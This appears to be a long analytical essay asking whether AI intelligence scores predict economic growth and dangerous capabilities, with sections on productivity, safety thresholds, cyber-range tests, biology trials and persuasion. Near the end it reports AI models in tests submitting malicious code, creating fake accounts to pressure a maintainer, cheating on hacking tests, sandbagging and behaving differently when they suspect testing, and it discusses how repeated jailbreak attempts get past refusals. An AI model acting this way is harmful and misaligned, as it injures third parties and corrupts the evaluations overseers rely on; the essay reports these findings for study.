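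The industry figures end in 2024, when AI agents could do very little paid work, so we can infer almost nothing about later models from the result. CSIS accepts that AI may be having effects inside companies that don't yet appear in the totals.

Researchers at the San Francisco Fed see a possible parallel with the 1990s. Bove recounts that American labour productivity began to accelerate faster than total factor productivity around 1996, and that the internet's full benefit reached total factor productivity only several years later. If AI follows that pattern, a boom may already have begun. CSIS doubts the comparison because output and hours were both growing quickly in the 1990s, while hours are now falling. The Fed researchers say that such booms can generally be confirmed only in hindsight, and this will probably be true of any AI boom.

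It is far too early to conclude that passing ARC-AGI-3, the learning-efficiency test, has no effect on the economy. No model passed it until September 2026, when OpenAI launched Astra, and the adjusted productivity figure covers a period that ended in March, when the best models scored below 1 percent. Gains on earlier tests have had more time to affect the economy. OpenAI's reasoning models improved steeply on ARC-AGI-1 from late 2024, and about fifteen months later the productivity figures showed no boom. That rules out a large and immediate effect, but few economists had expected one.

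### What economists expect

The largest survey of expert opinion is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public predicted AI progress and the state of the American economy.

On average, the economists gave a 47 percent chance to a "moderate" scenario for 2030, in which AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days and runs research laboratories with limited supervision. They gave another 14 percent to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms everyone at many tasks and runs a business as well as a competent chief executive. The AI experts gave the two scenarios a combined 62 percent, almost the same as the economists' 61 percent.

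The economists nonetheless forecast growth of about 2.5 percent a year, slightly above most official forecasts and close to the historical trend. When asked to assume the rapid scenario, they raised their forecast to 3.5 percent. If the extra percentage point lasted until 2050, the economy would be 25 percent larger than otherwise. They were unsure, and gave a range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in 2050 under rapid progress. Even the top of that range is far below the 20 to 30 percent that Davidson reports as Cotra's threshold for transformative AI.

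The survey records what people believe, and most of them answered before the largest advances of 2026. Economists who assume fast automation in their models can get much higher figures. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three cases for the years to 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a point to annual growth. In the extreme case, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenarios differ largely in how much work AI takes over, which no intelligence score measures.

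### The work that AI cannot do

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, and AI takes over tasks that used to fill 50 of them, at no cost. The people who did those tasks move to the rest. Each unit now needs only 50 hours of human work, so the same workforce can make twice as much. If AI takes over a share s of the work, the most that output can rise is

output after ÷ output before = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

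The last column below spreads the gain evenly over ten years.

| Share of work AI does | Largest possible rise in output | Extra growth per year over a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 times | 7.2% |
| 90% | 10 times | 25.9% |
| 99% | 100 times | 58.5% |

With ordinary growth of 3 percent added, growth in the 90 percent row would barely reach 30 percent a year. But the gain from automating a given set of tasks comes only once, so growth would fall back after the decade unless AI had also taken over more work or sped up invention.

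Most of the gain also comes late. Raising the automated share from 80 to 90 percent doubles output, as does raising it from zero to 50 percent. Even if a test score measured the automated share perfectly, it could climb steadily while growth stayed modest for years and then accelerated sharply.

No intelligence score measures that share. The amnesiac system that scores 90 on the ability battery could take over very few jobs completely. The formula's assumptions may also be wrong. Output rises by less than the formula predicts if displaced workers stay unemployed, and it might rise by more if customers can replace an expensive service with a cheap automated one, such as a classroom course with an AI tutor.

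Growth also depends on which tasks are left to people. Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. In his long-run model of AGI, computers eventually take over all the bottleneck work, and output then grows with computing power. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but these no longer limit growth. The ceiling in the table applies only while the tasks left to people are bottlenecks.

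High prices can keep the share of automated tasks low even when machines are able to do them. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

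Anthropic's historical comparison is more encouraging for forecasting from capabilities. Over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in jobs that were more exposed to robots, so a measure of what machines can do was correlated with economic outcomes over that long period. However, it measured job tasks rather than robots' general intelligence.

### Reliability and checking

A job usually consists of many steps, and one bad step can spoil it. If a system gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and mistakes are independent, its chance of completing twenty steps without error is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. At 99 percent per step, the chance is 82 percent. A system that scores 95 percent on a test of single questions can therefore fail most twenty-step jobs.

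If the system checks its work and repairs nine of every ten mistakes as it goes, its effective error rate per step falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and the share of jobs it completes rises to about 90 percent. The critic agent that the Center for AI Safety added to the Remote Labor Index works on this principle.

The simple sum also predicts that longer jobs should fail more often, but on the index, success was flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken professionals longer. Hours of human work seem to be a poor guide to how many steps will be difficult for a machine. In minutes, AI can produce digital art that would take a person a day, but it may fail to transcribe a short piece of music. Reliability still matters, but a forecaster can't predict where a system will fail from the length of the job alone.

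Using AI saves an employer time only if checking its work and redoing the failures takes less time than doing the job without it. If a job takes a professional ten hours, checking the AI's version takes two, and the professional starts again when that version fails, the expected time is two hours plus ten times the failure rate. At GPT-5.5's 6.3 percent success rate on the index, that is 11.4 hours, which is longer than doing the job without AI. At Astra's 20.8 percent it is 9.9 hours, almost no change. At Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent it is 7.9 hours, a saving of about a fifth.

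These numbers are only an illustration, and professionals who can tell in advance which jobs suit AI will do better. But the example shows how scores could rise for several years without producing any saving, and how a useful saving could appear soon after the success rate passes a break-even point.

Checking AI work may remain expensive. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human graders about older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while people had accepted 6.25 percent. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and noticing this required opening the 3D model, which was crude. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so human verification, rather than intelligence,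 will limit growth.

### When agents must work together

Shane Legg, who devised the universal measure, has since turned to this question. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, Imas, Koh and Legg argue that tests of a single AI agent miss what would transform the economy. They note that companies, not individuals, produce most economic output, and they expect transformation to depend on how well AI agents coordinate. Their *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) sets out the model behind the essay.

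Every worker in the model, human or AI, has some competence at tasks and some ability to coordinate. Competence raises what each worker produces in a company of any size. Coordination determines what happens as the company grows. More workers can divide the work more finely, but they also spend more time in meetings, misunderstand each other and pursue their own aims. In the paper's worked example, a company is most productive per worker at a size of

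1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination of its members. At a c of 0.75 the best size is six workers. At 0.97 it is about 57. As c approaches 1 the best size grows without limit, and above 1 a larger company always produces more per worker.

The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing. The product needs both skills, so a coder alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. Output per person rises from 5.0 in a team of coders to 13.8 in a mixed team.

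The example then adds an AI that is as good as the average individual at both tasks and at coordination, and that anyone can copy for a fixed price. This AI has reached human level by an individual test, but mixed human teams still beat it, and all fourteen people keep their jobs. Their pay falls because the copies make the product cheaper. The specialists' wage drops from 4.15 to 2.90, and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. In a short summary of the work, Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before employment, and describes the economy so far as "almost remarkably unchanged".

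Raising the AI's task skills above every human's makes each copy more productive, but the best size for an all-AI company stays at about seven copies. Raising its coordination above 1, however, lets a single giant AI company take over any market that is large enough. An AI could therefore get the maximum score for individual ability without causing the reorganisation that Imas and colleagues associate with transformation.

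The change may also be abrupt. In one version of the example, people can earn more outside the industry, the AI's task skills stay fixed, and its coordination rises smoothly from 0.80 to 1.04. Near 0.85, all-human companies can no longer compete, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero. A forecaster who had seen no effect up to 0.84 would have had very little evidence that this drop was coming.

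Imas and colleagues cite evidence that current AI agents coordinate poorly. In one set of experiments from 2025, multi-agent systems failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks. In another, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs.

This evidence may be going out of date. Hinchcliffe reports that in November about 1,000 of Anthropic's agents took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Such a proof is far easier to divide among agents than the work of most companies, because a program can verify each piece separately, but the large team was clearly productive on this task.

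The larger weakness is that nobody has measured coordination in the model's units, so nobody knows how far any system is from 1. Imas and colleagues describe their results as scenarios that follow from assumptions, not forecasts. The model gives a good reason to test teams of agents as well as single ones, but it does not provide a date.

### Slow diffusion and AGI taken literally

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known advocates of the view that AI will spread slowly. They regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. They argue that models can improve quickly, but useful products take longer, and adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. They therefore expect the main economic effects to take decades.

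Many economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey explained their modest forecasts by pointing to the long delays that followed electrification, the car and the personal computer, and to the years it takes to build power stations and data centres.

In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham replies that these arguments fail if AGI is taken literally to mean a system that can do every task any human can do, including physical work through robots. Cunningham imagines 100 million such systems, each equal to one worker, whose number doubles every year. Standard economic models treat them as additional labour. If labour accounts for two-thirds of production, doubling it every year multiplies annual output by 2^(2/3), a rise of about 59 percent a year. (Cunningham's draft says one-third, which seems to be a slip.) As companies invest the proceeds in more capital, output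 would soon double every year, until land, energy or minerals ran short.

Slow diffusion would not delay this for long. Suppose the economy closes only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a rate at which half of a fixed gap would remain after twenty years. If potential output doubles annually, actual output grows by 3.5 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second, 21 in the third, 37 in the fourth and 56 in the fifth, which makes the economy almost three times its original size. The first year's growth would look like an ordinary boom, and it matches the figure that the surveyed economists gave for rapid progress.

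Cunningham answers the other objections in the same way. Regulation would have to hold output further and further below its potential, which would give people more and more reason to get around it. If a bottleneck is a task that AI cannot do, then AGI has not arrived. Some customers might always prefer a human therapist or teacher, but this would affect workers' share of income, and the output of everything else could still double.

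Cunningham finds the survey hard to understand because its rapid scenario closely resembles AGI but adds only about 1.5 points to annual growth compared with slow progress. One reason may be that the scenario describes AI that surpasses people at many or most tasks, but not all. Under the bottleneck formula, AI that does 90 percent of all work can multiply output by at most ten, and this limit disappears only if AI does all the work. Economists who assumed that people would still have to do some of the work could reasonably forecast much lower growth, although perhaps not as low as 3.5 percent.

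The argument is persuasive about AGI as Cunningham defines it, but none of the intelligence scores measures whether a system meets that definition. A system could get full marks on both the ability battery and ARC-AGI-3 while people still had to do enough essential tasks for the ceiling to apply.

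## Comparing the scores with dangerous capabilities

AI can cause severe harm before many people use it, so if an intelligence score predicts danger, that link should appear sooner than any link with economic growth. Testers can also look for the link before anyone is harmed, by letting a model attack a simulated network or checking whether it helps volunteers in a laboratory.

Only the learning-efficiency measure allows a comparison with dangerous capabilities, because the ability battery has no totals yet for 2026 models and nobody seems to have estimated a universal score for a leading language model.

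### Thresholds by domain

The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic set separate thresholds for each domain.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers must also be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be sudden or irreversible and must not have been possible with the tools of 2021. A model rated High significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated Critical creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during its development.

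Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in its present version in July, has similar thresholds for weapons and AI research:

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without a person | Replaces the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
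| AI R&D automation | Critical: outperforms human research scientists, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |

In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful weaknesses. A model can reach Critical by inventing a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carrying it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

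The weapons thresholds mostly concern how much a model helps a person. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic asks whether a team with the model could manage without one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. An intelligence score describes the model alone. Two equally intelligent models could help people by very different amounts, for example if only one of them explained laboratory problems in a way a beginner could follow.

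Anthropic and OpenAI set very different thresholds for dangerous AI R&D automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of that pace, which would fit two such years into one and produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). On the same baseline, OpenAI's fivefold pace would produce a gain of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold, if it lasted a year. The companies use different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but Anthropic's threshold is clearly much easier to reach.

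Anthropic has already declared its threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company bases this decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Fable 5.2, the generally available version of that model, scored 97.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

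Opus 4.6's score of 0.5 percent on the same games was no more decisive. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### Two simulated networks

The best evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from hacking, because a tester can build a company network, tell a model to take it over and see whether it succeeds. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading models, calls these networks cyber ranges.

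The AI Security Institute's first network attack test, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. The network was small and weakly defended, and nobody was watching for intruders.

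The most advanced models tested on ARC-AGI-3 that spring all scored below 1 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, yet it became the second model to take over the small network, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* recounts. Mythos Preview was apparently not tested on ARC-AGI-3, so it can't be used for this comparison. Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3 but had never fully taken over the network. A forecaster who relied on the learning-efficiency score would have had no warning that GPT-5.5 could do so.

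The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network modelled on a company that does sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised on it, and its designers did not plant an attack route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

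| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Result on the institute's networks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Small network: 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No published score found | Small network: finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Small network: finished |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Hardest network: never finished |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | Hardest network: finished all 11 completed runs |
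| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | Hardest network: finished all 12 runs |

The bottom half of the table is the best evidence that learning efficiency predicts a dangerous capability. Solving Zero Energy also seems to have required something like the ability that ARC-AGI-3 tests. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute saw the Astra models form hypotheses about the network, test them and build their own tools, which it had not previously seen models do in its ranges. A player discovering the rules of an unfamiliar game works in much the same way.

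But this evidence comes from three models made by one company, and the newer ones were better at almost everything. Their release dates would have predicted the result equally well. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or computing power, as the institute acknowledges. The score also stopped being informative once models reached the top. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have nearly the same score on ARC-AGI-3, yet the median cost of taking over the network fell from $429 to $168. That difference would matter to a criminal who wanted to attack many companies.

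Some conditions in Zero Energy favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. Automated defences were running, but there was no security team to respond, so the result is not evidence that Astra could avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most real ones, which gives an attacker less to navigate but also fewer ways in. The institute regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

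The warning about Astra came from tests of its hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for the unreleased model and was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. ARC Prize published Astra's score on 2 September.

### Why success can look sudden

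A model may start completing a long attack after only a small improvement. Suppose, as in the earlier example of twenty-step jobs, that the 32 steps of the small network are equally hard and the model must get every one right. If it finishes 3 attempts in 10, its success rate per step is about 96.3 percent, since 0.963^32 is about 0.30.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 attempts in 10. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before. In the simple model, succeeding in 6 attempts out of 10 requires 98.4 percent reliability per step, so a gain of two percentage points would double the number of successful attacks. These percentages are only illustrative, because real models retry failed steps and the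 steps vary in difficulty. But neither ARC-AGI-3 nor the ability battery would reveal a two-point change in reliability at hacking.

The underlying ability seems to have grown more smoothly. The AI Security Institute also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. After more than a year of rapid progress in hacking, leading models still scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

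### One ability or several?

The common factor in AI benchmark scores seems to extend to hazardous knowledge. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined ordinary benchmark results for dozens of language models into one score for general ability and compared it with tests that developers were using to measure safety. One test was a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Models with higher general ability scores did better on these questions.

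This result is now mainly of historical interest. The models of 2024 answered questions and could hardly act on their own, and knowing the answers to an exam about hacking is far easier than taking over a network. The result also provides little evidence about learning efficiency, because Ren and colleagues built their general score from tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models were already improving quickly on those tests while still scoring near zero on Chollet's puzzles.

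Newer reports give reasons to expect a connection between the scores and dangerous capabilities. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvement in areas such as programming and autonomy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that Mythos and GPT-5.5 do extraordinarily well at cyber tasks although their makers trained them for a wide range of work. Programming and hacking overlap heavily, so a model that gets better at finding bugs will probably get better at finding security weaknesses. The same may not be true of other dangers.

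The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on several other tests of hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% |

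Astra improved on every test except the hardest. This fits the idea of a common ability, but most of the rates rose a little more than twofold, while the ARC-AGI-3 score rose about eightfold in the same harness and thirteenfold between the headline figures. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, and Astra still failed most of its medium and hard challenges. Someone who knew only that Astra had passed ARC-AGI-3 would probably have expected much better results.

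Even a perfect correlation between hacking and learning efficiency scores would not guarantee that models pass the learning test before they can hack dangerously. Suppose both scores start at zero and rise by one point a month, and a model can take over a small network at 10 points but needs 15 to pass the learning test. Models could then take over the network five months before they could pass the test. The gap was roughly the same in 2026, when models took over a small network in April and passed ARC-AGI-3 in September.

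A forecaster could correct for a five-month lag if it stayed the same, but one case isn't enough to tell whether it does, and the lag depends on the threshold a tester chooses. For Zero Energy there was hardly any lag, since the first model to pass ARC-AGI-3 was also the first to beat the harder network. The institute published that second result three months later.

Developers can also weaken the connection deliberately by removing only the dangerous material from training data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute found that this worked well and selectively for openly available models of proteins, though further training might restore what the filter had removed. If developers filtered large language models in the same way, a model could have a high general score but little knowledge of pathogens.

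### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The AI Security Institute tests chemistry and biology separately from hacking. By the end of 2025, the leading models it tested were better than people with PhDs at written troubleshooting, in which someone describes a failed experiment and asks what went wrong. A test of general ability would probably have predicted this, since the task mostly requires knowledge and reasoning.

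The companies' thresholds for known weapons depend on whether a novice would succeed with the model's help. A novice may not notice the detail an expert would have put in the question, or may understand the advice and still contaminate the sample.

To test this, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in mid-2025, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It assigned 153 novices to attempt standard laboratory tasks related to virology, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

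These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could hardly have detected a modest benefit at that stage. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis pooling the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance. The safest conclusion is that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, and that any help they gave was much smaller than their written answers suggested.

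Newer models may help more, and novices may have become better at using them. A model could also reduce the need for manual skill by controlling laboratory equipment, and OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that does the whole job this way. Training and reliable machines would then matter more than the user's dexterity, and a trial with human novices would underestimate the danger.

An ability-battery score could not replace such a trial, because a system can get full marks without specialist biology or laboratory skill. A learning-efficiency score would be an even worse substitute, because the games contain no biology and the main obstacle in the trial was physical work by people.

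### Persuasion

A system that could change the minds of millions of people might help someone win power or defraud the public. None of the three intelligence scores directly measures this ability. The closest measure is the test of social cognition that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose, but social cognition would be at most one part of the ability to persuade.

OpenAI classifies persuasion inconsistently. Its *Preparedness Framework* does not list persuasion among the domains it tracks or marks for research. But its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and Europe, includes harmful manipulation as a risk alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

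In a study by the AI Security Institute and its partners, published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. These changes increased persuasion more than making the model larger or tailoring the message to the person. A less capable model trained to persuade could therefore be more persuasive than a more capable one.

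The most persuasive models persuaded largely by supplying many facts and claims, and the methods that made them more convincing also made more of those claims false. A developer could therefore make a model more dangerous in this respect while lowering its score on a test of knowledge.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, later found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This comparison is more useful to a policymaker than an intelligence score because it shows what a campaign or a fraudster could gain by switching from people to machines. It does not show how long the effects last, or whether people would still listen if many rival campaigns used the same tools.

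### From a capability to harm

A test with safeguards off shows what a model can do for someone who has full control of it, which most people don't. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with restrictions on high-risk hacking and offers a less restricted version only to security professionals it has vetted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for an attack or a weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in careful companies looking safe, but his point seems right for models that stay under a company's control.

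Safeguards can improve as models become more intelligent. OpenAI tested its models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is the more capable model, but it might be the less dangerous of the two in public hands.

That would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky. But even with a refusal rate above 90 percent, OpenAI still has to catch many attempts through monitoring.

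None of these protections is secure once anyone can download a model, because users can remove its safeguards and its developer can't monitor how it is used. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute found that the best downloadable models were about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. If the gap stays that short, most of the time for preparing defences would come between the first closed model with an ability and the first downloadable one. The institute cautions that its finding does not predict whether downloadable models will match the sudden jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

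Defenders can use the same models. Sarma and colleagues recommend judging a new capability by whether it changes the balance between attackers and defenders, which depends on both how good the AI is and how quickly companies fix their software. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it committed more than $100 million to securing critical software. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

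According to Epoch AI, sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 is a reason not to worry, because it matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests and its launch brought no catastrophe. This is fair evidence that a capability does not lead straight to disaster, but weaker evidence that the capability is harmless. Safeguards, defenders or a shortage of skilled and motivated attackers could each explain a few weeks without a catastrophe.

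A model can also cause harm that no user asked for, so what it tends to do matters as well as what it can do. In July 2026, during a test by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, although when asked separately it frequently said such an attack would be harmful.

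Models' disposition to carry out unauthorised attacks of this kind does not consistently rise or fall as they improve. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, while newer Claude models did so less often than Mythos 5. However, the newer Claude models' outputs also mentioned more often that they were in a test, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use. Astra and the newest Claude models have nearly identical scores on ARC-AGI-3.

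Anthropic accounts for this with a threshold that depends partly on how people use the model. It applies to systems with at least a moderate capacity to act on their own and conceal what they do, if an organisation relies on them heavily and gives them access to sensitive assets. A company could cross the threshold by giving a model more access, without changing the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger in three parts: whether the company's models could act covertly, whether they are likely to try, and whether monitoring would stop them.

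A model's disposition can distort the tests too. OpenAI's framework includes research on sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in an evaluation than it would in real use. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found models cheating in all of its hacking tests, which can make a score too high. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is therefore reassuring only if the testers have good reason to think the model was trying, and they need to check how a model got a high score.

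## Routes to transformation that need no passing score

A specialised system can be dangerous despite scoring badly on an intelligence test, and several researchers argue that AI could also transform the world without scoring well. If they are right, a forecaster who waits for a high score will notice the change late. Those who disagree think that gaps in AI's abilities would keep people indispensable, and that economic growth would stay roughly the same unless AI were almost fully general.

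### A process for automating science

Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI allowed for a machine scientist, an idea he developed in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). There he described a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement (PASTA), meaning AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He thought something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century in history.

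His argument depends on a feedback loop. For most of history, larger populations had more ideas, the ideas produced more food and goods, and these supported a still larger population. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI systems that do research could restore it, because their owners could spend the money from an invention on more chips and run more such systems.

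Such a process could be very bad at following a film or a conversation in a noisy room. But "essentially all" is a demanding condition, because if AI did everything except choose which experiments to run, research could go only as fast as people made those choices. Karnofsky's process covers only one sector of the economy, but it might still need a wide range of mental abilities.

### Many services in place of one agent

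Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, reached a similar conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He doubted that advanced AI had to be a single agent with its own goals. He expected developers to build many services, each for a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a chip. Some of these services would develop new ones. Together they could eventually do anything a general agent could, and AI would improve AI without any single system rewriting itself.

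Each service in Drexler's collection would fail an intelligence test on its own, but the whole collection might get full marks if software routed each question to the right service. His argument is therefore stronger against testing systems one at a time than against the view that transformation needs a full range of abilities.

The industry has not developed quite the way he described. The most successful companies trained a few general models first and then adapted them to particular jobs, probably because what a model learns from one subject often helps with another. But developers now divide large projects among many agents with separate roles, which is closer to his description.

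### Which transformation comes first

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) asks in what way AI will first matter a great deal. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists candidates that include faster medical research, advanced robots, mass unemployment and better collective decisions. It then sketches three possible orders of events:

- **Silent intelligence explosion:** AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself quickly, and superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's.
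- **Turbocharged economy:** AI agents take on larger and larger tasks and drive growth in many industries, while research still needs people. An intelligence explosion comes later.
- **Epistemics first:** AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, before any system can act independently on a large scale.

The order matters because early changes affect who has power and what tools are available when later ones come. A government on the silent path would do best to prepare to automate safety research, while on the economic path it might first need laws for AI agents and a plan for people who lose their jobs.

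Forethought thinks planners give the silent path too much attention. It argues that technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems weaker than AGI should be able to change a great deal. It is more confident that the question matters than in any answer to it. Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the question either. AI has sped up work inside the leading labs without a visible boom in national productivity, which resembles the beginning of the silent path, but many people also rely on chatbots for information.

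### What an AI researcher could do without

AI R&D automation is the best case for testing these ideas, because it has gone furthest and companies publish figures on it. The table estimates how many points a hypothetical research system would need on each of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery. The system works only through software. It writes code, prepares data and runs experiments on existing chips, but it never builds hardware or attends meetings. The estimates are rough and do not come from Hendrycks and colleagues.

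| Ability | Would the system need it? | Points needed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science and common sense, but hardly any history or culture | 4 |
| Reading and writing | Yes, to read papers and report results | 10 |
| Mathematics | Yes, to analyse experiments and devise training methods | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Yes, to explain odd results and plan the next test | 10 |
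| Working memory | Only for text, and most of the tasks use images or sound | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Disputed, because written notes might replace it | 0 to 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Yes, to produce many ideas and recall facts without inventing them | 10 |
| Visual processing | Hardly, because the numbers behind a chart are usually available | 0 |
| Auditory processing | No | 0 |
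| Speed | Hardly, because its owner can run more copies | 0 |
| **Total** | | **46 to 56** |

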